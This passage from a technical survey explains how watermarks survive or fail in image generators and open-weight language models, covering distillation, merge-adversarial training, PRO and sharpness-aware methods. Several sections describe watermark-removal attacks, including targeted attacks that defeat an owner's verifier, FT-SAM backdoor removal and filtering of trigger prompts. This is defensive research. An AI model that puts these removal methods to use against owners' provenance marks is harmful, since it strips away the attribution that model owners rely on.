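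The trigger may also protect the message in a simpler way. AquaLoRA and SleeperMark both add a pattern that doesn't depend on the picture, and their message-writing networks have the same design. But AquaLoRA adds the pattern to every output, so when the model is trained on clean pictures, the pattern counts as an error and is removed. SleeperMark adds nothing when the prompt has no trigger, so training on ordinary captions produces no such error, and the message can fade only as a side effect of other changes. WatermarkDM also uses a trigger and still fades, which suggests that a trigger is not enough and that the pattern's independence from the picture also matters. Nobody has tested the two features separately in an otherwise identical watermark.

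Wang and colleagues tried trigger strings of 2 to 14 characters and found that watermarks with longer triggers survived 5,000 steps of LoRA training better, though the marked model's pictures differed slightly more from the original's. The trigger should also be rare, because training on captions that contain it would directly affect the message.

SleeperMark gains this persistence by limiting what the watermark can do. A picture made with an ordinary prompt contains no message, so SleeperMark can't label a picture found on a social network as artificial. It helps an owner prove that an online service runs their model, if the service passes prompts on unaltered. An owner who needs every picture to carry a mark can't separate the watermark from ordinary prompts in this way, because the mark must then appear in the same pictures that a fine-tuner will correct.

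### Making the marked weights costly to change

WaterMAS, the white-box watermark that De Sousa Trias and colleagues store as a small image in frozen weights, reverses SAM. The image takes up 3,072 weights, scaled to resemble the weights around them, in positions that the owner keeps secret. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the ordinary task loss at the current weights.
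2. It moves only the marked weights a distance of 0.01 in the direction that lowers the task loss.
3. It computes the gradient of the task loss there with respect to the other weights.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates the unmarked ones, to lower the loss at the original point and, with a much smaller weight, to raise it at the displaced one.

SAM takes a step that raises the loss and then trains the loss at that point to be lower, whereas WaterMAS takes a step that lowers the loss and trains the loss there to be higher. If this works, even the most favourable small change to the marked weights makes the model worse.

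In a predecessor to WaterMAS, Tartaglione and colleagues (2020) made several copies of the network at each training step, added random noise to the marked weights in each copy, and trained the network so that the copies performed badly. WaterMAS replaces the noise with one gradient step, as SAM does for random-noise training, and this saves time. On the small network MobileNet, one pass through the data took 57 seconds with WaterMAS, 8 minutes 32 seconds with the noisy copies, and 13 seconds without a watermark.

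Raising the sharpness of the task loss doesn't conflict with lowering the sharpness of L_w, because they are different losses. Suppose a model has one weight and sits at the minimum of both, where the task loss has curvature h_task and the watermark loss has curvature h_w. An attacker who will accept a rise of c in the task loss can move the weight by at most √(2c/h_task). The watermark loss then rises by

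½ · h_w · (2c/h_task) = c · h_w/h_task.

The owner wants this ratio to be small. With h_w = 100, h_task = 1 and c = 0.01, the attacker can raise L_w by 1, which is enough to make a bit unreadable. Flattening L_w to a curvature of 4 reduces the rise to 0.04. Sharpening the task loss to a curvature of 25 instead has the same effect, because the attacker can't move as far.

This ratio also avoids the rescaling objection, because making a weight ten times larger and compensating elsewhere divides both curvatures by 100. An attacker can look for the direction with the highest ratio, and large networks usually have many directions in which the task loss hardly changes. Sharpening the loss around a few thousand weights removes only some of them.

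De Sousa Trias and colleagues could still read the mark after training a ResNet-18 classifier for 25 more passes, which lowered its error on CIFAR-10 from 13.6% to 11.1%. A steep loss around the marked weights would explain this, since training that lowers the task loss should push those weights back whenever they stray. But the mark also survived every other attack in the series, including ones that left the classifier no better than guessing. A comparison over 3,072 values can detect a faint resemblance, so the mark may have survived fine-tuning whether or not the loss was steep.

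In a more direct test, the attacker was given the secret positions and destroyed the mark. This reduced accuracy by 36.6 percentage points for SwinT, 10.2 for MobileNet and only 1.4 for VGG16, all classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Many thieves would accept a loss of 1.4 points. The older method with noisy copies did better on two of these three networks: destroying its mark reduced accuracy by 34.5 points on MobileNet and 5.2 on VGG16. These losses were measured without retraining the network's other weights, which would probably recover much of the accuracy.

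A thief who doesn't know the positions could try reordering the network's units. This leaves every output unchanged, so the steep task loss doesn't protect the watermark, and the verifier would look for the image in the wrong places. The owner might be able to undo the reordering by comparing the suspect model with the original.

The approach also assumes that the fine-tuner's loss resembles the owner's, which is reasonable for the classifiers and the one image-segmentation network in these tests. But when the watermark is in an image decoder's output, fine-tuning on clean photographs lowers the loss by removing the watermark, so no steep rise in loss keeps the weights in place. The owner would have to make image quality depend on the same weights that produce the watermark. The 2026 fingerprinting system partly does this, since resetting its fingerprint module also ruined the images.

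## Watermarks in open-weight language models

Developers also release language models with open weights, and users fine-tune them as freely as they do image generators. Text has no fine detail that could hide a faint pattern, so a text watermark has to influence which words the model chooses. Further training on ordinary text still removes it, for much the same reason that fine-tuning on clean photographs removes Stable Signature. Two groups have tried to prevent this by simulating damaging weight changes during training.

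### A secret preference for some words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

Many text watermarks follow a 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, known as KGW. A secret key and the preceding token determine a pseudo-random list of green tokens, typically a quarter of the vocabulary. The program adds a fixed bonus to the green tokens' logits before picking the next token. A bonus of 2 multiplies the probability of each green token relative to any other token by about 7.4, which would raise the green tokens' combined probability from 25% to 71%. If a token that isn't green already has a probability close to 100%, the bonus changes very little. Predictable text,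 such as a calculation, therefore carries a weaker watermark.

To test a text, the verifier uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the count in an unmarked text of T tokens has mean γT and standard deviation √(Tγ(1 − γ)). For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.1. Requiring at least 66 green tokens keeps the false-positive rate below 1%, provided the tokens behave like independent draws.

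A verifier can detect even a weak preference for green tokens if the text is long enough. If further training leaves a model choosing green tokens 30% of the time, the verifier should detect about 20% of its 200-token texts but more than 99% of its 2,000-token texts. Detection also depends on the accepted false-positive rate. Text researchers usually allow 1% or 5%, while many image experiments use one in a million or less. At one in a million, the verifier would detect fewer than one in 1,000 of the 200-token texts.

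### Training the model to imitate its marked self

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the bonus. Gu and colleagues proposed distillation in 2023 to make the model prefer green tokens without special sampling. In one version, the original model writes marked text with the bonus, and the owner fine-tunes a copy on it. In the other, the copy learns from the full set of probabilities:

1. A frozen original model reads a passage and gives its probabilities for the next token at each position.
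2. The program adds the bonus to the green tokens, which gives the teacher's probabilities q_t.
3. The copy in training gives its own probabilities, p_θ, without any bonus.
4. The program adjusts the copy's weights θ to lower the watermark loss,

L_w(θ) = Σ_t KL( q_t ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) ).

Here x_<t is the text before position t, and the KL divergence measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the teacher's, with zero meaning they agree. The teacher is the original model with the bonus added, so this one loss trains the copy both to produce the watermark and to match the original's text quality.

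Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, distilled KGW into Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They detected the mark in 98.7% of English texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model and is usually lower for more natural text, rose from 3.8 to 5.4. Adding the bonus for green tokens during sampling instead gave 5.7, so the increase seems to come from preferring those tokens and not from distillation. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 67.5%.

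Ordinary writing contains green tokens only at the chance rate, so fine-tuning a marked model on it penalises the model's preference for them. *PRO* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *OpenMarkX*) tested this by fine-tuning a marked model on different kinds of text. The mark became much harder to detect after fine-tuning on ordinary text or on text with the preference reversed, but fine-tuning on marked text preserved it.

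### Quantisation, pruning, merging and fine-tuning

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well several watermarks survive common changes to a model's weights. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, applied the changes, and had each version write 100 news-article continuations of 200 tokens each.

Two of the marks were distilled, KGW and KTH, a scheme that picks each token with the help of a secret sequence of random numbers. The others edit the weights directly. GaussMark adds secret random noise to some of the weights, and the verifier checks whether the gradient of a text's log-probability lines up with that noise. Unremovable adds a layer that gives each token a fixed secret bonus or penalty. The table shows detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5%:

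| Change to the model | KGW, distilled | KTH, distilled | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 99% | 78% | 96% | 99% |
| Half the weights set to zero (Wanda) | 100% | 79% | 97% | not tested |
| Merging with 30% of the original | 82% | 18% | 82% | 98% |
| Merging with 50% of the original | 50% | 15% | 68% | 93% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 48% | 24% |
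| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 29% | 23% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 66% | 51% |

Each figure is based on only 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little. The KTH watermark had almost disappeared after fine-tuning, since its figure was close to the 5% expected by chance.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. These quantisation and pruning methods try to keep the model's behaviour the same, which also preserves the mark. Merging mixes the weights of two models to combine their skills without more training. This test merges the marked model with the unmarked original, which moves the weights back towards the original. In practice, people would mostly merge models that all descend from the marked release, and someone who already has the original can avoid the mark by using that instead. Gloaguen and colleagues chose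 this merge because it is a demanding test that others can repeat.

LoRA damaged the watermarks less than full fine-tuning did. After 2,500 steps, distilled KGW was still detectable in 52% of texts when the training data were web text, and in 99% when they were maths problems. Unremovable also did well at first, partly because LoRA doesn't change its extra layer. But common open models have no such layer, so a user can recognise and delete it.

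Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to put the watermark into weights that fine-tuning was less likely to use for removing it. They distilled KGW, removed it by fine-tuning on web text, and compared the weights. They then distilled it again, changing only the weights that had been further from their original values after marking than after removal. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, detection was 22%, the same as without this restriction. After maths training, it was 69% with the restriction and 55% without it, but Xue and colleagues found no advantage in a larger maths test on Llama 3 8B, where the two versions scored 22% and 23%. The choice of weights seems to depend too much on the text used to find them.

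### The subject of the new training matters

All the detection rates in the table come from news text, even for the model fine-tuned on maths. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the watermark had weakened more on maths. Scharff and colleagues measured the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on German instructions cut detection in German from 98.8% to 14.0%, and fine-tuning on maths cut detection in maths from 95.8% to 21.4%. Detection rates for these two models were still 25% to 41% in subjects they hadn't been fine-tuned on.

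One exception to the pattern is that fine-tuning on French reduced watermark detection in maths text to 21.0%, as low as fine-tuning on maths did. This may be because maths leaves the model little choice of words, so the watermark is weaker to begin with and a smaller loss makes it undetectable.

### A mark in the final layer

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, put a text watermark into the final layer alone. This layer multiplies h, the model's internal representation of the text so far, by a matrix U to produce the logits. They replace U with

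U + GSP.

The matrix P maps h into a space where passages with similar meanings are close together. S maps this position approximately to one of a fixed set of green lists, and G adds the bonus for that list. The owner fits P and S separately, without retraining the language model. Since the list depends on meaning, a paraphrase should produce a similar list. Bakshi and colleagues still detected 91% of paraphrased texts from Llama 2 7B at a false-positive rate of 1%.

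The verifier reads the mark by computing how much more probable the text is under the marked model than under the original:

(1/T) · Σ_t log [ p_marked(x_t | x_<t) / p_original(x_t | x_<t) ].

The owner must keep the original final layer private, so the method doesn't work for a model whose unmarked weights are already public. The typical score of unmarked text also depends on its source, so the owner has to set the threshold using sample texts and has no formula for the false-positive rate.

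To simulate an attack, Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on web text with LoRA for 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. They compared OpenStamp with GaussMark, Unremovable and distilled KGW. All four marks faded in Llama 2 7B, but OpenStamp's remained the easiest to detect, and the ranking was similar in Mistral 7B. In a separate test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca collection of instructions and answers:

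| Mark | Detection in news text | Detection in answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |
| Unremovable | 97% | 71% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Distilled KGW | 95% | 9% |

OpenStamp does not flatten L_w, so something else must explain these results. The verifier's detection method may partly explain them, because comparing the two models' probabilities also improved detection of the other marks. LoRA is also a weak test of a mark in the final layer, because it often leaves that layer unchanged. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, Unremovable's detection rate was 94% after 500 steps of LoRA on web text but 24% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning.

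An attacker could also target the final layer. Bakshi and colleagues filled it with random numbers and retrained only that layer. After 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model. Retraining the layer from scratch therefore takes a lot of training, but an attacker can start from the watermarked layer and adjust it, which should take far less.

### Training against a simulated merge

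Scharff and colleagues designed merge-adversarial training to make distilled marks survive merging. The owner starts with the unmarked model, θ₀, and trains a copy, θ. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It takes a passage and computes the teacher's probabilities from the frozen original, with the bonus for green tokens.
2. It draws a random share a between 0.1 and 1.
3. It forms a temporary mixture, θ_M = a·θ + (1 − a)·θ₀.
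4. It computes L_w for the mixture.
5. It carries the gradient back to θ, updates θ, and discards the mixture.

SAM takes a short worst-case step, whereas merge-adversarial training always moves the weights straight back towards the original model, by up to 90% of the distance between the two models. It therefore doesn't need a second gradient to find the direction. Like RoMa's path smoothing, it is meant to keep L_w low along an expected path, but here the owner knows exactly where the path ends.

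In a smaller model, training with the share fixed at 0.3 gave lower detection than training with random shares for every mixture tested, including the one used in training. Perplexity also rose from 6.3 to 9.4. Training against a single weight change seems to fit the model too closely to that change.

The method worked well against merging. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned one marked copy of Llama 3.1 8B on German and another on maths, then merged the two in equal parts. The table shows detection at a false-positive rate of 1%:

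| Language or subject of the text | Ordinary distillation | Merge-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 47% |
| German | 22% | 70% |
| Maths | 8% | 53% |

After ordinary distillation with KTH and another scheme, AAR, merging with an equal share of the unmarked original cut detection to about 2% and 7%, respectively. With merge-adversarial training, detection stayed at about 87% and 88%. The training was otherwise the same, so the simulated merges caused these gains. For KGW, the owner also restricted the bonus to the teacher's 100 most likely tokens, so that comparison isolates the effect of the simulated merges slightly less well. The gain was smaller in Qwen 2.5 3B, where detection after an equal merge rose from 27% to 45%.

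Merging two fine-tuned copies should partly restore a mark. If fine-tuning moved the copies by u₁ and u₂ from the same marked weights, an equal mixture is (u₁ + u₂)/2 from those weights, which halves each change. German detection was higher in the merged model than in either copy with merge-adversarial training, but maths detection with ordinary distillation was only 8% in the merged model, compared with 25% and 21% in the copies. A bowl-shaped loss can't explain this drop, because its value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Either L_w has a ridge between the two copies, or something besides L_w reduced detection. Scharff and colleagues suspect that maths training makes the model more certain of its next word, which leaves less room for the mark.

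### Little help against fine-tuning alone

Scharff and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models before any merge. Each cell gives detection after ordinary distillation, then after merge-adversarial training:

| Fine-tuned on | English text | German text | Maths text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% / 98.0% | 98.8% / 99.0% | 95.8% / 96.4% |
| German | 35.4% / 33.8% | 14.0% / 17.1% | 25.0% / 28.5% |
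| Maths | 34.9% / 36.1% | 41.4% / 39.8% | 21.4% / 24.4% |
| French | 52.0% / 51.4% | 42.2% / 53.8% | 21.0% / 27.0% |

After fine-tuning, seven of the nine differences are below four points, and three of those seven favour ordinary distillation. Each rate comes from about 500 texts, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Only the 12-point gain in German after French training is clearly larger than that.

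Scharff and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reliably makes watermarks survive changes after release, but their results support this only for merging. A likely reason is that fine-tuning doesn't move the weights along the line used in training, so keeping L_w low on the way back to the original weights gives no protection against it.

### A penalty on forgetting

The earlier method that Scharff and colleagues credit with improving persistence under fine-tuning is PRO. It differs from ordinary distillation in two ways.

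The first is a mark that the language model can learn more easily. KGW's green lists follow no pattern that the model can recognise, so it has to memorise them piece by piece. Xue and colleagues replace the lists with a small network that reads the preceding words and gives every token a bonus or a penalty. They train this network together with the language model. The verifier uses the trained network to score each token in a text and averages the scores.

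The second is a penalty for being easy to change. Xue and colleagues reverse all the bonuses and penalties to make a second teacher. Its loss, L_anti, is low when the model prefers the tokens that the mark should discourage. At each step, the program computes g, the gradient of L_anti, and simulates one move of length s that lowers L_anti. It then trains the model to minimise

L_w(θ) + β · [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − s · g/‖g‖) ].

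The term in brackets measures how much effect one step of forgetting would have. Xue and colleagues set s to 0.1 and β to 5. As in SAM, the program treats the direction of the step as constant with respect to θ.

This applies SAM's normalised gradient step to a text watermark, but the resulting penalty is different. To second order, the bracket equals

s‖g‖ − ½ s² · ĝᵀHĝ,

where ĝ = g/‖g‖ and H is the Hessian of L_anti. The first term penalises the size of the gradient, as SAM does. The curvature term has the opposite sign from SAM's, because the simulated step goes downhill. The method therefore makes the slope towards the reversed mark gentler, but it doesn't directly penalise sharp curvature in L_w.

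Xue and colleagues prove that a smaller gradient limits how far L_anti can fall after a small enough change to the weights. They assume that the penalty has made the gradient smaller, and they don't bound the detection rate itself.

They tested PRO on Llama 3 8B with full fine-tuning. The table gives detection in general web text at a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Change to the model | KGW, distilled | PRO |
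|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% |
| Merging with 50% of the original | 30% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 300 steps | 48% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 1,500 steps | 23% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning on code, 300 steps | 63% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning on code, 1,500 steps | 26% | 39% |

PRO did better throughout, and its text had lower perplexity before any change (4.2 compared with 4.9). But after 1,500 steps the verifier still missed about six texts in ten. After the same number of steps on Alpaca, detection was 17% at the stricter false-positive rate of 1%.

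The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. Xue and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. After merging each model equally with the original, AUC was 0.77 for distilled KGW, 0.82 for PRO without the penalty, and 0.87 with it, so the learnable mark and the penalty each added about 0.05. A much longer simulated step, with s = 5, lowered AUC to 0.79. This comparison tested only merging, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributes under fine-tuning.

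### More training on the mark

Owners can also make a watermark last longer by distilling it on more text. When Xue and colleagues increased PRO's distillation text from 32 million to 160 million tokens, detection after 1,500 steps of maths training rose from 29% to 72%. Perplexity before the maths training also rose, from 4.0 to 5.3, so the extra distillation probably made the watermark stronger as well as more persistent.

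Gloaguen and colleagues tried a much larger increase on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They compared the usual 40 million tokens of distillation with 9 billion, and also trained a model from random weights on 9 billion tokens with the marked teacher. Detection at a false-positive rate of 1% was as follows:

| Training | Web text, 2,500 steps | Maths, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Usual distillation | 47% | 48% |
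| Long distillation | 63% | 81% |
| Marked from the start | 57% | 91% |

They suggest that a model watermarked from the start keeps its preference outside the new subject because it has never learned to write unwatermarked text. The gains on web text were smaller, and training a large modern model this way would be expensive.

A larger bonus for green tokens is a simpler way to make a watermark more persistent. Scharff and colleagues trained a small Llama model with simulated merges. Raising the bonus from 2.0 to 2.5 increased detection after an equal merge from 60% to 89%, but also raised perplexity from 6.3 to 7.1. A method that makes marks more persistent should therefore be compared with a simpler mark at the same perplexity, since some of its advantage may come from a stronger preference for green tokens.

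## What the robustness tests show and leave out

Random weight noise and gradient ascent both prepare a watermark for weight changes of limited size. Someone trying to remove the watermark can make larger changes, as long as the model stays useful. Evidence that flattening works as a security measure therefore has to come from tests against real removal attempts, and some of those tests are much harder than others.

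### A limit on distance and a limit on usefulness

During training, the owner looks for the weight change that raises L_w most among all changes up to a certain length. The attacker's problem is different:

maximise L_w(θ′) subject to Q(θ′) ≤ Q(θ) + c,

where θ is the released weights, θ′ is any other set of weights, Q measures how badly the model does its ordinary job, and c is the loss of quality the attacker will accept. The distance between θ and θ′ does not appear. Good weights without the mark may lie far from θ, or close to it in a direction that the owner's search missed.

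Gan and colleagues concede that a limit on lost accuracy would describe attackers better than a limit on how far the weights move. They call APP, their gradient-ascent defence, "only a prerequisite" for surviving attackers limited by lost accuracy. They still defend the distance limit because most attackers fine-tune the released weights, which probably keeps the new weights fairly close to the originals. They add that APP did better than other methods against practical attacks.

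Gan and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved an ordinary watermarked classifier about seven times as far as the perturbations used in APP training, which weakens their argument about closeness. They also plotted trigger success around an APP-trained classifier and found that it stayed high over a wider area than around an ordinary one. This suggests that the protection extends beyond the distance used in training, but the plot covers only two directions in weight space.

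The practical attacks are better evidence. Gan and colleagues repeated all six attacks with four other target classes for the "TEST" pictures. After the attacks, average trigger success ranged from 80% to 95% with APP and from 10% to 33% with ordinary embedding, so APP's advantage isn't limited to one target class.

Distance from the released weights is irrelevant if the attacker trains a new model from scratch. Fei and colleagues tested this attack on a CycleGAN that turns photographs into Monet-style paintings. Their attacker could only query the marked model, and trained a substitute on its inputs and outputs. Bit accuracy for the noise-trained mark was 79% when the substitute learned to match the paintings pixel by pixel, and 72% when it also used an adversarial loss. For the earlier mark, trained without weight noise, the figures were 73% and 66%.

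A flat region around the original weights can't explain this difference, because the substitute has weights of its own. Noise training may have produced a stronger pattern, or one that is easier to copy, which could also partly explain why the mark persists under fine-tuning.

### Gentle and harsh fine-tuning

A watermark can seem robust because the test was gentle. The classifier watermarks, for example, survived fine-tuning only at low learning rates. Gan and colleagues' harsher test starts at a learning rate of 0.05 and halves it every five passes, so the rate is still about 0.0016 in the last five of the 30 passes. The high rate moves the weights a long way at first, and the lower rates then let the classifier settle. Small differences in the rate can matter too. In Pham and colleagues' tests, doubling it defeated most backdoors protected by rehearsal alone.

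The amount of data also affects the result. Zhu fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers that contained various backdoors, using different numbers of clean pictures. Trigger success afterwards was:

| Backdoor | 5,000 pictures | 2,500 pictures | 500 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a fixed patch) | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| Input-aware (a trigger that varies with the picture) | 10.4% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
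| SSBA (another varying trigger) | 65.3% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| LF (a low-frequency pattern) | 69.2% | 93.9% | 98.9% |

A test with 2,500 pictures would suggest that the Input-aware backdoor usually survives, but one with 5,000 would suggest the opposite. The number of training steps probably changed too. If each run made 100 passes through the pictures in batches of 256, as in Zhu's main experiments, it took about 2,000 steps with 5,000 pictures and about 200 with 500.

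More steps don't always make a stronger attack, though. When Hu and colleagues had the encoder, they brought Stable Signature's bit accuracy below 66% in 1,000 steps, going through 4,000 pictures once in batches of four. In the OmniMark tests, Stable Signature was still at about 70% after 10,000 steps. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but OmniMark's bit accuracy of 83% after 10,000 steps may be a poor guide to how it would do against Hu and colleagues' attack.

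### What a fair test has to fix

To compare two watermarks fairly, researchers should give the attacker the same data and training budget in both tests. The budget includes the number of steps, the learning rate, the choice of loss and the number of attempts. Each attack should train the parts of the model that carry the mark. Researchers should then compare the marks at the same image quality and false-positive rate, with the same number of outputs for the verifier to examine.

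A robustness result can depend entirely on which parts of the model the test fine-tunes. Stable Signature's mark would look very robust in a test that used only LoRA, and so would SleeperMark's in a test that changed only the image decoder.

Removing a watermark helps an attacker only if the model still produces good images. Qi and colleagues measured image quality after compressing models marked with Cert-LAS. Verification always succeeded after moderate quantisation and pruning. It failed more often when they stored the weights in 4 bits, but the images were also much worse.

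Fei and colleagues write that removing their watermark from StyleGAN2 meant raising FID to about 300, which makes the generator useless. That figure comes from tests that pruned, rounded or added noise to the weights. The tests did not fine-tune the model afterwards, as fine-pruning does, and attackers may be able to repair the damage that way.

A low detection threshold can make a weak mark look strong. Fei and colleagues say that a bit accuracy above 70% keeps both false positives and missed detections below 1%. They base this on a threshold of 60 matching bits out of 100, but an unmarked picture reaches 60 matches by chance 2.8% of the time. A false-positive rate below 1% requires 63 matches, and at 70% bit accuracy the verifier would then miss about 5% of marked pictures. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the verifier would recognise 92% of pictures from the CycleGAN substitute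 with 79% bit accuracy, but only 39% from the one with 72%.

Different detection rules can also give very different results for the same model. After a targeted attack on Cert-LAS, Qi and colleagues got 96.5% with one rule and 67% with a less sensitive one. The first rule compares the private classifier's confidence on the suspect model's pictures with its confidence on a clean model's, and counts any shift towards the watermark, however small. The second counts only pictures that the classifier puts in the wrong class.

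Qi and colleagues give the sensitive rule a false-positive rate of one in a million. This assumes that an unmarked suspect is equally likely to lean either way, which may not be true of a different model. The unmarked generator SDXL scored 31% on the wrong-class test, compared with 12.5% for the reference model. No unmarked suspect exceeded that test's 42.6% threshold, but this doesn't establish the sensitive rule's error rate.

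Examining more outputs doesn't always help as much as it does for OmniMark. A larger sample measures the watermark signal left after an attack more precisely but doesn't strengthen it. Checking the attacked Cert-LAS model with 100 noisy copies and 100 pictures took 2.2 hours and gave the 67% result. Using ten times as many copies or pictures took more than 20 hours and gave the same result.

When each customer has a different string, a test should also count accusations against the wrong person. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* counts a match with another customer's copy as a false positive and measures how often the system identifies the right customer. According to the paper, combining two copies can produce a string that points to someone uninvolved.

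### Attackers who know the defence

Most removal tests use an attacker who fine-tunes without knowing how the mark works. Qi and colleagues also ran attacks designed for three particular marks. In each case they trained the marked model to pass the owner's test as unmarked, while limiting the total weight change. The attack on SleeperMark aimed to defeat its extractor, and the attack on Cert-LAS aimed to defeat its private classifier. The attack on WatermarkDM made the marked pictures resemble those from a clean model.

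WatermarkDM was undetectable after a weight change of length 0.4, and SleeperMark was undetectable after one of 0.8. At 0.8, Cert-LAS was still detectable in the test with noise but not in the one without. A change of length 0.8 spread evenly over the model's 860 million weights would move each by less than 0.00003. The pictures probably stayed good, but Qi and colleagues report no measure of their quality after these attacks.

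Each attack relied on something the owner keeps secret, such as the trigger, the extractor or the private classifier, so the results show what could happen if that secret leaked or a verifier turned dishonest. A public detection service would also give attackers some information. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker altered watermarked images using only a detector's answers. Using such answers to change a model's weights would presumably be harder.

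A thief who runs the stolen model as an online service might not need to change its weights, because the service can check prompts for a trigger. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure how unexpected each word in a prompt was. Prompts containing WatermarkDM's or SleeperMark's trigger had a suspicion score of about 96%, compared with 12.5% for the ordinary prompts that Cert-LAS uses. The printed formula can't give a score below 50%, so they must have calculated the scores another way. A service could reject suspicious prompts or delete the odd characters, and a flatter L_w would not prevent this.

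### Removing marks with sharpness-aware training

Fine-tuning with SAM can remove hidden trigger responses like those in black-box watermarks. Zhu calls the method FT-SAM. The person using it has some clean pictures, knows nothing about the trigger, and applies SAM to the ordinary classification loss. With clean pictures equal to 5% of the training set, Zhu got these averages over ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, a larger and harder collection:

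| Treatment | CIFAR-10, trigger success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Tiny ImageNet, trigger success | Tiny ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 91.2% | 89.6% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.8% | 91.8% | 41.8% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 2.5% | 92.1% | 1.2% | 52.2% |

On CIFAR-10, removal cost no accuracy on average. On Tiny ImageNet it cost about four points, which an attacker might or might not accept.

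Ordinary fine-tuning often fails here because the gradients on clean pictures are small, as they are after rehearsal. SAM computes the gradient after a step that increases the loss on clean pictures, so the gradient is larger. Suppose the loss is 2δ², where δ is a weight's distance from the minimum. At δ = 0.001, the ordinary gradient is 0.004. After an ascent step of 0.1, it is 0.404, about 100 times larger. In Zhu's measurements, larger ascent steps also produced larger gradients.

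FT-SAM also changes some weights much more than others. It scales the ascent step so that, for the same gradient, a weight twice as large moves four times as far. In all ten backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, the units that responded most to the trigger tended to have large weights. FT-SAM shrank those weights most, which weakened the backdoor without the need to locate it first.

SAM can help either side because the owner applies it to L_w and the attacker applies it to the ordinary loss, which doesn't include the watermark. The larger gradients in the attacker's SAM training move the weights away from the marked model. An owner can partly prepare for this by training with SAM too, though in Pham and colleagues' tests this worked less reliably on ImageNet-10 than on CIFAR-10.

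SAM may add less to an attack on an image decoder, where ordinary fine-tuning on clean photographs already pushes directly against the mark.

### Defences that still need a harder test

Wide flat minimum watermarking came out before Hu and colleagues' attack, which in any case targets latent diffusion models. Fei and colleagues' fine-tuning test used each generator's usual losses. For StyleGAN2, these losses train the generator to make realistic faces but don't require it to reproduce a particular unmarked photograph. Reverse pivotal tuning, which removed a different watermark from StyleGAN2, does require this and would be a harder test of the noise-trained watermark.

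OmniMark came out after Hu and colleagues' attack, but its fine-tuning test seems to have been weaker than that attack, since it did less damage to Stable Signature. For RoMa, Xie and colleagues report how many more fine-tuning steps the watermark survives than earlier watermarks do. That number depends on the learning rate and loss, and an attacker can change both.

No one seems to have published an attack tailored to any of these three defences. Such an attack would concentrate on weight changes that the owner's training did little to protect against, for example the few steepest directions after random-noise training, or directions away from the path that RoMa smooths.

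### Careless users and determined attackers

Ordinary fine-tuning tests closely resemble the way watermarks are erased by accident. A hobbyist who teaches a model a new style isn't trying to remove its watermark, and uses a common tool at its usual settings until the pictures look right. Before release, a developer can run the most popular fine-tuning recipes and measure how many of the resulting models still carry the watermark. It doesn't have to survive every recipe, because if nine in ten adapted models still carry it, most of their pictures remain identifiable.

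An attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. They can't check the result without the owner's extractor, but they can practise on another model. Hu and colleagues measured their success with a publicly available extractor for Stable Signature. An attacker could use it to tune the learning rate and length of training, then apply the same settings to a model with a secret extractor. To be safer, they can train for longer than seems necessary. A flatter L_w would require more of this extra training, which increases the risk of degrading the images.

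The extra training may not take an attacker long. The workshop version of RoMa reports an improvement of about 33 times. If a defence slowed Hu and colleagues' 14-minute attack by that factor, the attack would still finish in about eight hours. The attacker could then publish the cleaned weights, and anyone who downloaded them would have an unmarked model without doing any fine-tuning.
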